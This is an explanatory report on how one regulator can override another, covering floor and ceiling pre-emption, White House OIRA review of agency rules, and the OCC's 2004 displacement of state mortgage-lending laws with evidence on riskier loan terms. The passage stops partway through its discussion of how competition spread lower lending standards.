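# When one regulator can override another, and how pre-emption shapes safety outcomes

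## How one authority overrides another, and what a safety floor is

Several authorities usually regulate the same product. An American carmaker has to satisfy a federal safety agency and the legislatures and courts of fifty states, and a company selling across the European Union has to satisfy EU law and 27 national governments. When two authorities disagree about how safe the product must be, a legal rule has to settle which one prevails. Override is any legal power by which one authority blocks, replaces or sets aside another authority's rule or decision. The best-known kind is pre-emption, in which the law of a higher level of government displaces the law of a lower level, as when an act of Congress cancels a state's safety standard.

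Override also happens between bodies at the same level. A super-regulator is a body whose job is to review or overrule other regulators. A sector regulator, which is responsible for one field such as medicines, banking or vehicles, may need the super-regulator's agreement before a rule can take effect. Either kind of override can remove a demanding rule or impose protection on a government that didn't want it.

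### The forms of override

*Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, divides pre-emption by statute into an express form and two implied forms, field and conflict pre-emption. The remaining forms of pre-emption work through agencies or courts.

- Express pre-emption: Congress writes into a statute which state rules the federal law displaces. Under the federal vehicle-safety act, a state standard must be identical to the federal standard on the same aspect of a car's performance.
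- Field pre-emption: federal law takes over a whole subject, and states may not add to it. Nuclear safety is such a field.
- Conflict pre-emption: a state rule falls because nobody could obey it and the federal rule together, or because it obstructs what Congress was trying to do. If federal law banned avocados with more than 7% oil and a state banned those with less than 8%, no seller could satisfy both.
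- Review before publication: an agency must show a draft rule to a reviewing body first. OIRA, the White House office that reviews US agencies' significant rules, can send a draft back.
- Veto: one body can cancel another's finished rule. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of US financial regulators, can set aside a rule of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by a two-thirds vote.
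- Waiver: the higher authority forbids something and then grants exceptions. The US Environmental Protection Agency can lift the federal ban on state vehicle-emission standards for California.
- Referral to a court: one authority asks judges to strike at another's rule. The European Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice over a national rule that breaches EU law.

Field pre-emption removes the most state law. In a 1947 case about grain warehouses, the Supreme Court threw out state-law claims even where the federal standard was weaker. A state can sometimes keep its rule if its reason for the rule differs from the federal one. California barred new nuclear plants until a state agency found that there was adequate storage for the spent fuel, and the Court let the law stand because the state's motive was the economics of electricity supply rather than radiation safety.

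Conflict pre-emption is the hardest to predict because it can depend on what a court thinks the federal rule was for. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the plaintiffs argued under state law that Honda had been negligent in designing a car without a driver's airbag. Federal rules let carmakers choose among restraints. The vehicle-safety act also contained a clause preserving liability under state common law, and the Court accepted that the act did not expressly bar the claim. It still blocked the lawsuit because a duty to fit airbags would have defeated the federal aim of a mix of restraint systems. In effect, federal law set an upper limit on what states could require. Eleven years later, in *Williamson v. Mazda*, which involved the same act, the Court allowed a lawsuit over a rear seat belt. The federal rule had again given carmakers a choice, but the Court did not think the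 choice mattered much to the regulator, so it treated the rule as only a lower limit.

### Where the power comes from

In the United States, federal law can override state law because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes it "the supreme Law of the Land". A federal agency's regulations count as federal law for this purpose if Congress gave the agency the power to issue them. To decide whether federal law displaces a state law, judges look for what Congress intended. They have sometimes started by presuming that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety, but Adkins and colleagues show that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently. In 2016 the Court appeared to drop the presumption for statutes with an express pre-emption clause.

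An executive order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*. An order with that basis may override state law. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, concluded that an order telling the oil company Sable Offshore to run its pipelines would override conflicting California laws, because the Defense Production Act of 1950 authorises such orders. The opinion is the executive branch's reading of its own powers and does not bind courts. Without a statute or constitutional power behind it, an order can only direct federal officials, which is why the December 2025 executive order on state AI laws did not displace any of those laws, as Bullock (2025) points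 out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*.

The Court of Justice established in *Costa v ENEL* (1964) that EU law has primacy over national law, although the EU treaties contain no supremacy clause. Under later rulings, a national judge who finds a conflict must not apply the national rule. Much of the EU's safety law works through harmonisation, which replaces differing national rules with one common rule. Some of these laws set only a minimum level of protection. The working-time directive, for example, caps the average working week at 48 hours, but a member state may choose a lower cap. Other laws set both a minimum and a maximum level of protection. Under the directive on unfair commercial practices, a member state generally may not ban a sales tactic that the directive permits, even to protect its consumers better.

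### Floors and ceilings

American lawyers call these two designs floors and ceilings. Under floor pre-emption the higher law sets a minimum and lower governments may require more. Under ceiling pre-emption the higher law also bars lower governments from requiring more, so a single level applies everywhere. The Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholar Authors Discuss Their New Books on Federal Preemption* gives the federal air-quality standards as an example of a floor: California and Connecticut have set stricter ones, while laxer state standards give way. (Glicksman and Levy (2007), in *A Collective Action Perspective on Ceiling Preemption by Federal Environmental Regulation*, use "ceiling" for the upper limit alone, which might leave states free to ask for less.)

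Congress uses the same constitutional power to set regulatory floors and ceilings, but *Asymmetrical Regulation* (Buzbee, 2007) argues that they differ in principle because they leave very different institutions in place. A floor keeps other regulators at work, along with the courts, where injured people can bring out evidence that an agency never saw. A ceiling ends both roles. Buzbee prefers to call a ceiling a "unitary federal choice" because one institution decides once and nobody else may decide again. He wrote that ceilings had been rare until legislators and agencies took them up in the year or so before his article, for matters as different as product approvals and the risks of chemical plants.

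Supporters of a ceiling usually cite cost and certainty. A company that sells nationally would rather meet one standard than fifty, and it can plan a factory or a product line if it knows the standard will hold. When Congress took up car emissions in 1965, a Senate committee warned of chaos for manufacturers, dealers and drivers if each state wrote its own requirements. Supporters also argue that federal agencies have scientific expertise that a state legislature or a jury lacks.

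Glicksman and Levy give further reasons for federal rules, all of them cases in which states acting sensibly for themselves produce a bad result for the country. When smoke drifts downwind, the state with the factory collects the taxes while its neighbour breathes the pollution. States may also relax their standards to compete for industry, each afraid to hold firm alone, in a "race to the bottom". These are good reasons for a federal minimum but poor reasons for a maximum, because a state that demands more than the federal rule is neither sending pollution to its neighbour nor competing for factories. The case for a maximum has to rest on the cost of varied standards, or on states writing severe rules to push a necessary but unwelcome facility, such as a radioactive-waste site, over the border.

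Buzbee's main argument against ceilings is that regulators fail in ordinary ways. They work from old information, put off revising rules, and come under the influence of the industries they oversee. A ceiling locks in the single decision-maker's mistakes. With a floor, a state that sees a problem sooner can act on it, and other states can watch the results. In *Preemption Hard Look Review, Regulatory Interaction, and the Quest for Stewardship*, Buzbee adds that companies asking Washington for pre-emption are usually asking for less regulation. He wants judges to take a "hard look" at an agency's claim that state law is doing harm, not to refuse every request for pre-emption, and to give the agency more latitude if it has first published its evidence and taken comments. Other scholars on his side of the debate also accept some ceilings. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Scholar Authors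 Discuss Their Books on Preemption Part Two* allows for them where physical requirements directly conflict, or where varied rules would destroy large economies of scale.

Adler (2013) favours leaving most policy to the states for a reason unrelated to stricter protection. Businesses and taxpayers can move away, and the threat of their leaving discourages excessive regulation. The same mobility drives the race to the bottom, but Adler sees it as a benefit. Whether it is one depends on whether state rules start out too strict or about right for the people who live under them. Glicksman and Levy report that environmental scholars disagree even about whether the race happens. Adler's argument is weaker for rules about products than for rules about factories, because a manufacturer can escape a state's factory rules by building elsewhere but can escape its product rules only by giving up the customers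 there.

### Three states and one federal rule

The safety floor is the lowest level of protection the law requires across all the places and sectors where people use a product. It differs from the effective standard, which is the level a maker builds to. The effective standard can exceed the safety floor when the maker sells one version everywhere.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between them. State A requires no protection (0), State B requires 2 and State C requires 5. Congress then passes a federal rule of 3.

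| | No federal rule | Floor pre-emption | Ceiling pre-emption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required in State A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Required in State B | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Required in State C | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Safety floor (lowest requirement) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Effective standard if one version must satisfy every state | 5 | 5 | 3 |

A mortgage lender can write a different contract in each state. *Preemption of State Law for National Banks and Their Subsidiaries* (Murphy, 2004) describes a Georgia law that limited prepayment fees and dealt with counselling for borrowers. A lender could follow those terms in Georgia and use others in neighbouring states. For a product like this, the effective standard in each state is what that state's law requires. Ceiling pre-emption raises protection for borrowers in State A from 0 to 3 and in State B from 2 to 3, but lowers it from 5 to 3 in State C. With equal numbers of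 borrowers in each state, average protection rises from 2.33 to 3, though a floor would have raised it to 3.67. If States A and B are the same size and State C has more than half of all borrowers, the ceiling lowers the average.

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and companies build it into products in many sectors. Suppose its developer trains one model and releases it everywhere. The model must reach 5 to be sold in State C, so users in State A get 5 as well, although their legislature asked for nothing. A federal floor of 3 changes nothing for anyone. A federal ceiling of 3 allows the developer to drop from 5 to 3 in all three states. The safety floor rises from 0 to 3, as it did for the mortgage, but every user may have less protection than before, even in State A, where the legal requirement has risen.

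The possible loss is the gap between the strictest state's rule and the federal rule. If no state requires more than 3, a federal ceiling of 3 takes nothing away on the day it starts, but it prevents states from requiring more later. If Congress displaces the state rules without replacing them, the federal level is 0, and so are the safety floor and the legally required effective standard.

All of this assumes that the maker cannot or will not make separate versions, and that it stays in State C. If C is a small market, the maker may leave it and build to 2 for the other two states. The requirements also have to lie on one scale, so that a product at 5 also satisfies a rule of 2. The avocado seller could not have met both of its requirements this way.

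In 1967 a House committee recognised that carmakers could cope with differing emission rules by building every car to the strictest one. According to Glicksman and Levy, the committee objected that buyers all over the country would then pay more for a benefit that only one region enjoyed, and it preferred national standards. What looks like free protection for State A can therefore also be seen as a cost that buyers did not ask for.

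Whether AI fits the assumption is debatable. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay about the constitutional limits on state AI laws, argues that online companies can now locate users, check identities and switch features on or off state by state, and that AI companies already adjust their products to different jurisdictions. That seems right for an age check or a notice telling users they are talking to a machine. It is less convincing for a rule about how a developer trains or tests the underlying model before release, because the same trained model may answer users in every state. An AI law can contain both kinds of requirement, in which case a ceiling would affect the first kind as it affects mortgages and the second as it affects a product with a single version.

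### Strictness on paper and results

The numbers in the table show what the law requires, not how many injuries, loan defaults or deaths occur. Stricter requirements may not reduce these outcomes.

Enforcement is one reason the level required on paper can differ from the protection people get. Glicksman and Levy note that a state can add protection even by enforcing a standard weaker than the federal one, because a second enforcer makes violators more likely to be caught and can add to the penalty. If federal law removes the state's power to enforce, the required level stays at 3, but compliance may fall. On the other hand, a state that requires 5 but has no inspectors may provide less protection than a federal agency that requires 3 and inspects.

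A stricter rule may also do less good than a looser one. In the *Geier* case, the Department of Transportation had chosen not to require airbags in every car at once because it wanted to keep costs down, encourage better technology and give the public time to accept airbags. The blocked lawsuit would have imposed a stricter standard than the federal rule. Determining whether that standard would have saved more lives requires crash records, just as judging a mortgage rule requires figures on defaults and foreclosures from before and after the change.

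## White House review of federal agencies' rules

The best-known super-regulator in the United States is OIRA, part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in the White House. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may spend years writing a rule on water pollution, but if the rule is significant, the agency cannot publish it until OIRA has reviewed the draft.

Presidents have had some system for reviewing agencies' rules since 1971, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking*. In 1981 Ronald Reagan issued Executive Order 12291, which told agencies not to regulate unless the benefits to society outweighed the costs. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviewed nearly 2,800 rules that year. Bill Clinton replaced the order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is still in force. He limited review to "significant" rules, which reduced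 the number to between 500 and 700 a year, and required OIRA and the agencies to disclose parts of the process. OIRA completed 450 reviews in 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*.

### From draft to publication

An agency begins by sending OIRA a list of the rules it plans and marking the ones it considers significant. OIRA makes the final decision, usually within ten working days. Clark (2025), in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, gives the criteria, which he issued as OIRA's acting head. A rule is significant if it may:

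- affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or do material harm to an industry, the environment, or public health or safety;
- conflict with what another agency is doing;
- change the budgetary effect of grants, fees or benefit programmes;
- raise novel legal or policy issues.

The last criterion lets OIRA review almost any rule on a new subject. Clark's guidance also covers documents in which an agency tells companies how it interprets existing law, though these are not formally rules.

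The agency must then show that the benefits of its rule justify the costs. For a rule above the $100 million threshold, it predicts what would happen without the rule, compares stricter and looser versions, and chooses the one with the largest net benefits (benefits minus costs) unless a statute requires otherwise. Suppose a strict version would bring $500 million in benefits at a cost of $300 million, and a looser version $400 million at a cost of $100 million. The strict version protects people better, but its net benefits are $200 million, compared with $300 million for the looser version, so under the order the agency would choose the looser one.

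OIRA asks agencies to discount future benefits at 3% and at 7% a year, so benefits count for less the further away they are. A benefit worth $1 million in 20 years counts as about $554,000 today at 3% and about $258,000 at 7%. Discounting makes it harder to justify a rule against a slow-developing cancer than a rule against car crashes. Agencies may also describe benefits they cannot put a price on, and the order directs them to take those into account.

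The agency submits its completed draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which has 90 days to review it, with a possible 30-day extension. A desk officer, the OIRA analyst responsible for that agency, circulates the draft to other agencies and White House policy staff, who check it against the statute, the economic analysis and the president's priorities. Companies and campaign groups can ask to present their views to OIRA during this period, and OIRA must disclose these contacts. A rule normally goes through this review twice, once before the agency publishes the proposal and again before it publishes the final version.

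The review can end in several ways:

- Cleared without change: the agency may publish its draft as it stands.
- Cleared with change: the agency revises the draft during the review and publishes the revised version.
- Returned: OIRA sends the draft back with a letter, usually public, explaining its objections. It may object that the analysis is poor or that the rule conflicts with the president's policies.
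- Withdrawn: the agency takes its draft back, sometimes because OIRA asked it to.

OIRA, the White House office that reviews draft rules, rarely returns them formally to agencies. The most detailed account of the process is *Rulemaking* (2003), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, which examined the files on individual rules. After a new administrator took over in July 2001, OIRA returned 21 of nearly 400 drafts in eight months, more than in the previous seven years combined. In the next 15 months it returned only 2 of more than 850. Agencies may have learned what the new administrator would reject, or OIRA may have been raising its objections earlier. OIRA told GAO that it can have its greatest influence before an agency formally submits a draft, while the agency's position is still flexible. The formal review can then take as little as a day.

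### Two rules that OIRA changed

In 2001–02 the EPA drafted a proposed rule on cooling-water intakes at large existing power stations. These intakes can kill fish and other aquatic life. Electricity industry representatives contacted OIRA and recommended letting each plant choose how to limit the damage, based on conditions at its site. OIRA then suggested similar changes, and the EPA made them.

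GAO reports that the new approach was likely to have somewhat lower benefits than the EPA's original but cost much less, so its net benefits were much larger. The change reduced environmental protection but improved the rule's performance on the executive order's test. Critics and supporters of OIRA could both cite these facts. The files don't show whether the industry persuaded OIRA or whether OIRA would have reached the same view on its own.

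The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) returned the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's final draft of a rule on devices that warn drivers of a soft tyre. OIRA thought the agency had not shown that it had chosen the best alternative. The agency added estimates for other options and revised the rule. For the first few years, the new version let carmakers install a cheaper system that could miss several tyres losing pressure together. In *Public Citizen v. Mineta* (2003), a federal appeals court ruled that this violated the tyre-safety law Congress had passed. Had the rule survived, the federal vehicle-safety act would have kept states from requiring the better system. When OIRA gets a rule of this kind weakened, it lowers both the federal minimum and the most that any state may require.

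### How often rules change

Most statistics about OIRA count how many rules changed during review, regardless of the direction of the change. GAO examined 85 of the roughly 400 drafts that were changed, returned to the agency or withdrawn from review between July 2001 and June 2002. The 85 came from nine health, safety and environmental agencies, and OIRA had significantly affected 25 of them, or 29%. (The Congressional Research Service's later summary, "more than a third", is too high.) The share of all reviewed rules must have been lower, because GAO left out drafts that passed unchanged. Of the 25, OIRA secured significant changes to 17, including 14 from the EPA, returned 7 and asked an agency to withdraw one. In 34 of the other 60, it mainly suggested edits to the preamble, which explains a rule but does not bind anyone, or asked the agency to invite comments on a particular point.

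Six years later, GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) again examined reviewed rules. It found changes in 10 of 12, and in 5 of those 10 the changes affected the binding text. For instance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had wanted companies to keep reserve samples of dietary supplements for three years, but the final rule required two.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *Behind Closed Doors at the White House*, published in 2011, gives much higher figures. Over the ten years to June 2011, 84% of the EPA's rules changed during review, compared with 65% of other agencies' rules. The rate was 64% under George W. Bush and 76% under Barack Obama. These figures include rules with only small changes, and OIRA's public database did not show who had suggested the changes. GAO read the drafts and found that review had a significant effect in fewer than a third of its cases, even though it had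 selected only rules that had changed or stalled.

The center also studied 1,080 meetings that OIRA held with outside parties. Of the 5,759 people who attended, 65% represented industry and 12% public-interest groups. In 73% of the reviews that involved meetings, OIRA met only with industry. Rules discussed at a meeting were 29% more likely to change. Lobbying may explain that difference, but lobbyists also seek meetings about the most contentious rules, which other government officials are likely to want to change anyway.

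In *When US presidents push for regulatory reform*, the political scientists Haeder and Yackee summarise their research on more than 1,500 final rules that OIRA reviewed between 2005 and 2011. For about 120 of these, they used plagiarism software to compare the text before and after review. They report in an article for the politics site Good Authority that agencies altered about 20% of a rule's text on average, and more than 70% in 5% of the rules.

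Haeder and Yackee also sorted agencies by political leaning, using expert opinion and a survey of federal executives. OIRA was more likely to seek changes from agencies with a liberal reputation, such as the EPA and the Department of Labor, and the changes it sought were larger. This was true under both Bush and Obama, so a Republican president's hostility to those agencies cannot fully explain it. One possible reason is that liberal agencies write more expensive or more contested rules.

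The percentage of altered text is a poor guide to how much protection changed. Replacing "three years" with "two years" in the supplements rule cut the requirement by a third, but plagiarism software would barely register it. Rewriting a preamble could alter 20% of a document without changing any requirement.

### Whether review only weakens rules

The Center for Progressive Reform described OIRA as a "one-way ratchet" that exclusively weakens agencies' rules. That claim is very hard to prove because, as the Center also complained, OIRA does not disclose its changes. Haeder and Yackee more cautiously write that their results are not conclusive evidence of a deregulatory purpose, since they did not record what each change did. In principle, Republican presidents could be using review to loosen rules and Democratic presidents to tighten them.

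GAO's files suggest that OIRA loosened rules more often than it tightened them. Concern about cost prompted many of its significant changes, which included dropping or delaying requirements and adding cheaper ways to comply. For example, the EPA removed manganese from a waste rule's list of hazardous substances at OIRA's suggestion, after steel manufacturers and a chemical company had objected to the listing. None of the examples in GAO's summary made a requirement stricter, though in some cases OIRA only had the agency recalculate costs and benefits.

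OIRA has also asked agencies to regulate more. Its review can push a rule in either direction, unlike override powers that a statute limits to one, and since 2001 it has sent public "prompt letters" suggesting new action. In September 2001 it urged the FDA to finish a rule requiring food labels to list trans fats, and the FDA issued the rule in 2003. The letter supported an existing plan, since the FDA had proposed the rule in 1999. A prompt letter is much weaker than a return, because an agency may ignore the letter but cannot publish a significant rule that OIRA has not cleared. Even if OIRA favored neither more nor less regulation, it would therefore have more power to block protective rules than to bring about new ones.

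In 2001 OIRA asked the public to name existing rules that the government should change or rescind. The Mercatus Center, a university research centre, made 44 of the 71 nominations. A former head of OIRA ran the centre's regulatory programme. OIRA gave high priority to 23 nominations, including 14 from Mercatus. One concerned a rule requiring new central air conditioners to be 30% more efficient, which the Department of Energy later reduced to 20%. The next year OIRA also invited suggestions for expanding rules, and more than a quarter of the responses asked for stricter or new ones.

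Researchers writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compared the estimated costs of 160 rules at the proposal stage and in final form in 2012 and 2013. The estimate rose for 74 rules, fell for 46 and stayed the same for 40. If OIRA's review regularly removed expensive requirements, one might expect more of the estimates to fall. But public comments and new data also affect the estimates, and a higher figure can come from better accounting rather than a stricter rule. In addition, 49 of the rules came from independent agencies, whose rules OIRA did not then review. The comparison also misses any changes OIRA made before a rule was proposed. It is therefore only weak evidence against the claim that review tends to weaken rules, and it does not show that OIRA strengthens them.

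Supporters of White House review value it for coordinating agencies, making regulation more efficient and keeping agencies in line with an elected president's aims. Acs and Cameron's *Does White House Regulatory Review Produce a Chilling Effect and "OIRA Avoidance"* lists several prominent Democrats among these supporters, including the former OIRA administrators Cass Sunstein and Sally Katzen. Review also appears to make agencies do more analysis. The American Action Forum's *Recent Trump Executive Orders Fundamentally Restructure the Administrative State* observes that independent agencies, which were outside the system, generally produced thinner analysis than the agencies inside it. Better analysis may show that a requirement achieves little or that a small addition would save many lives, so whether it lowers or raises protection depends on the rule.

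The same test applies when an agency wants to repeal a rule, so review can also protect existing safeguards from a hasty decision. That protection weakened in October 2025, when Clark limited reviews of deregulatory actions to 28 days, and to 14 days for the repeal of rules that an agency considers plainly unlawful. He also encouraged agencies to skip public comment on the 14-day repeals. Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, warns in The Regulatory Review's *DOGE Is Dead, But Deregulation Is Just Getting Started* (2025) that analysis, coordination and accountability will suffer. Another order that year required agencies to eliminate ten rules for each new one. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026), the changes made the procedure favour revision and repeal. This bias in the written procedure makes the ratchet claim easier to defend for 2025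 than for the decade that the Center for Progressive Reform studied.

### Delay and the rules that agencies never propose

A rule protects nobody while OIRA reviews it, even if OIRA later clears it unchanged. Dudley puts the average review at 60 days, while Crews (2026) says in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* that reviews typically take about two and a half months. Among 501 reviews in which outside parties lobbied OIRA, the Center for Progressive Reform found 59 that lasted more than 120 days and 22 that lasted more than 180.

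OIRA's review takes up a small part of the time needed to make most rules. The 16 rules in GAO's 2009 study took about four years on average, and one took nearly 14. Two reviews of 60 to 75 days add up to four or five months, roughly a tenth of that average. However, the official figures understate how long OIRA can delay a rule, because informal review before submission does not count towards the 90-day limit.

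Review might also discourage agencies from proposing rules. An agency that expects OIRA to reject a rule may not write it, or may split one expensive rule into several cheaper ones to avoid attention. Acs and Cameron looked for both effects in 25 agencies between 1995 and 2010. They needed to separate the effect of review from that of the president's appointees, who may not want to regulate. They therefore compared 18 of the agencies with the other seven, which were independent commissions whose members the president appointed but whose rules OIRA did not review.

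They found neither effect. OIRA under Bush had scrutinized agencies such as the EPA especially heavily, yet those agencies did not propose fewer rules above the $100 million threshold. They did propose fewer rules below it, but the president's appointees appeared to be the cause. These results are reassuring about the number of rules, though an agency could have proposed just as many and weakened each one to get it past OIRA. Because OIRA operated throughout the period, the study could only compare heavier review with lighter review, and could not show how many rules agencies would propose without any review.

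### Independent agencies since 2025

Researchers can no longer make the same comparison for new rules, because on February 18, 2025 Donald Trump brought the independent commissions under White House review. Congress had set up these commissions to work at some distance from the president. Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), argues that they exercised executive power without enough accountability to the president and, through him, to voters. It requires them to send OIRA their significant draft rules, and compliance began by April 21. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the order applied to at least 20 bodies. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its regulation of banks.

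The order also lets OMB stop an independent agency from spending money on particular activities, where the law allows. It bars the agency's staff from advancing a legal interpretation that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's unless one of them authorises it.

Former OIRA leaders and other observers told Communications Daily that review might not substantially alter rules from agencies that already answered to Trump, but could slow them down (*Path for FCC in the OIRA Review Process Seems Unclear and 'Cumbersome'*, 2025). On May 22, about a month after the system started, OIRA finished a quick review of a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposal for closer oversight of the bodies that certify radio devices. It was the first FCC rule OIRA had reviewed since 1982, according to Ballotpedia. Other early reviews of commissions' rules were also short.

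The president gained more direct control on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of similar commissions probably now serve at the president's pleasure, although the Court protected the Federal Reserve's governors in a separate case. A commissioner who resists OIRA now risks dismissal. Commissions may also avoid sending drafts that the White House would dislike. If so, OIRA's records would show few changes even though the president's influence had grown.

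OIRA could already review FDA rules on AI in medical devices and NHTSA rules on self-driving cars, since both agencies belong to executive departments. The 2025 order extends this review to several more agencies that regulate uses of AI. These include the FTC, which acts against deceptive business practices; the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the bank regulators, which oversee lenders that use AI; the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees investment firms; the Consumer Product Safety Commission; and the FCC. The first rule on a particular use of AI is likely to raise a "novel" issue and so count as significant even if it costs little. OIRA can also review guidance on how an old law applies to AI.

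This review does not cover an agency's case against a single company, though the president's interpretation of the law binds the agency's lawyers there too. OIRA also cannot review a state's AI law. It can review a federal agency's attempt to displace one, because under Clark's guidance a rule can be reviewed if it raises significant questions about the balance between federal and state power.

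## The US bank regulator that displaced state lending laws in 2004

A federal agency can also override state law on its own, using powers Congress gave it long before. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury Department, charters and supervises national banks, which compete with state-chartered banks and independent mortgage companies. In January 2004 it exempted national banks from most state limits on the terms of a loan. Over the next three years lenders of every kind made riskier mortgages, and by the end of 2008 about two million American mortgages were in foreclosure. The OCC's rule was only one possible cause, but because it exempted some lenders from the state limits and left others bound by them, economists have a way to separate its effect from those of other causes.

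### The state laws and what replaced them

States had passed their own lending laws because federal law covered so few loans. The Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 restricted abusive terms, but only on mortgages with very high interest rates or fees. Those made up about 1% of subprime mortgages, the loans that lenders make to borrowers with weak credit. North Carolina passed the first comprehensive state law in 1999. By January 2007, 20 states and the District of Columbia had one, according to Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2015), in *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*. The state laws covered more loans than the federal act and restricted terms such as:

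- prepayment penalties, which charge borrowers for paying off a loan early and so make it expensive to switch to a cheaper one;
- balloon payments, which leave a large sum due at the end;
- negative amortisation, in which the monthly payments don't cover the interest and the debt grows;
- lending without checking that the borrower can repay.

National City Bank, which owned a subprime lender called First Franklin, asked the OCC whether it had to obey Georgia's law. On August 5, 2003, the OCC decided that it did not. Murphy records that the decision displaced Georgia's counselling requirement and its limits on interest rates, prepayment fees, other fees and refinancing. It also displaced a borrower's right to cure a default by catching up on missed payments.

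The OCC proposed a general rule the same day and issued the final version five months later. *Bank Activities and Operations; Real Estate Lending and Appraisals* exempted national banks from state laws that would "obstruct, impair, or condition" their lending powers. It listed the subjects on which state law was displaced, including repayment schedules, interest rates, loan-to-value ratios, disclosures and licensing. State law on contracts, fraud and other wrongs, debt collection and zoning still applied, as long as it affected lending only incidentally. The exemption covered companies that a national bank owned, but not sister companies under the same parent.

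The OCC replaced state limits, such as bans on specific loan terms, with two general federal standards that relied on the judgement of bank examiners. The first barred national banks from making consumer loans based mainly on what they would collect by seizing the home, without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. Banks could judge that ability by "any reasonable method". The second barred unfair or deceptive practices. The OCC acknowledged that it had no authority to define particular practices as unfair or deceptive by rule, so it would have to pursue them bank by bank.

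The 2004 rule was ceiling pre-emption for national banks, meaning states could not hold them to stricter standards than the federal ones. Borrowers in states with no lending law gained a little protection from the new standards, while borrowers in stricter states lost the specific limits in their state laws. The OCC also determined that the rule was not "significant", a 
designation that would have sent it to OIRA for review.

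### The OCC's reasons

The OCC argued that credit had become a national business, and that a bank that had to follow each state's rules would absorb the cost, pass it on to customers or withdraw products. As an example, it cited the 250 days of programming needed to adapt one computer system to lending laws in three states and the District of Columbia. The largest figure it cited, $44 million in start-up costs for six banks, came from a California law on minimum-payment warnings rather than a mortgage law.

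There was better evidence from Georgia, where a state law could hold an investor who bought a loan liable for the original lender's violations. Investors had stopped buying certain Georgia mortgages, and many lenders had stopped making loans there. The state amended the law in 2003.

If the exemption from state lending laws saved national banks a lot of money, their parent companies' shares should have risen more than usual when the OCC announced it. Whalen (2004), an OCC economist, tested this in *The Wealth Effects of OCC Preemption Announcements*, using 43 holding companies made up mainly of national banks and 75 made up mainly of state banks. He found no strong evidence that the national-bank group as a whole gained. Smaller companies operating in several states did gain more than the others, which fits the argument that fixed compliance costs burden them most. Weak price movements don't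 prove that the savings were small, because investors may have expected a court or Congress to reverse the OCC.

The OCC's other main argument was that its own supervision made state limits unnecessary. It called evidence of predatory lending by national banks "scant" and pointed to its enforcement record, though most of the cases it listed concerned credit cards or payday loans. State attorneys general agreed that most mortgage complaints involved non-bank lenders. But they opposed the rule and warned that most major subprime lenders now belonged to corporate groups that also owned banks.

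### Comparing lenders before and after

A rise in risky lending after 2004 is weak evidence by itself that the OCC's rule had an effect, because standards were falling almost everywhere. A better test compares national banks with independent mortgage companies in states that had lending laws, since the rule exempted the banks from those laws but not the mortgage companies. States without lending laws provide a further comparison, because the rule had no state lending law to displace there.

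Suppose, with invented numbers, that in states with lending laws, the share of loans with a certain risky term rises by 20 percentage points at national banks and by 5 at their competitors. The gap has widened by 15 points. Something other than the rule might have caused this, such as a change in interest rates that affects large banks more. If so, the gap should also widen in states without lending laws. If it widens by 3 points there, the estimated effect of the rule is 15 minus 3, or 12 points. The method assumes that without the rule, the gap would have changed by the same amount in both groups of states.

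Few other cases of override allow this comparison. When Congress sets one standard for the whole country on one day, no group remains under the old rules to compare against.

### Riskier loan terms at national banks

Di Maggio and colleagues applied this method to about 7 million mortgages that lenders had sold to investors. The table shows how national banks' lending changed after the rule, relative to other lenders'. The changes in loan terms are in percentage points, although the paper describes them as percentages.

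| | States with lending laws only | Adding states without them as a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Prepayment penalty | +14 points | +15 points |
| Adjustable interest rate | +11 points | +1 point (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Negative amortisation or balloon payment | +4 points | −1 point (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Borrower's credit score | −41 | −8 |

The result for prepayment penalties is strong. The 14-point rise in their use is large, given that an average of 32% of loans in the first comparison carried one. The rise was 15 points in counties on either side of a state border, and 18 points when the economists paired each national bank's loan with a similar loan in the same postal code. National banks and their competitors had moved in parallel before the rule. National banks also became 10 points more likely to impose a penalty that lasted longer than state law would have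 allowed.

Most of the other changes shrink or disappear in the second column. National banks also made more adjustable-rate and negative-amortisation loans in states without lending laws, so the OCC's rule cannot explain that shift. The summary of the journal version, *Partial Deregulation and Competition*, mentions only prepayment penalties among the changes at national banks.

Prepayment penalties may keep rates lower for everyone, because without them customers whose credit improves refinance elsewhere and leave the lender with the riskiest loans. But a penalty can lock an unsophisticated borrower into a higher rate than they qualified for, and it helps make terms such as negative amortisation profitable.

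### How competition spread the lower standard

Other lenders still had to obey state law, but they now competed with banks that were exempt from it. New Century, a large subprime lender, warned investors in its annual report for 2004 that exempt competitors might "capture market share" from it. A lender in that position could limit itself to safer customers or offer riskier loans of the kinds that state law still permitted.

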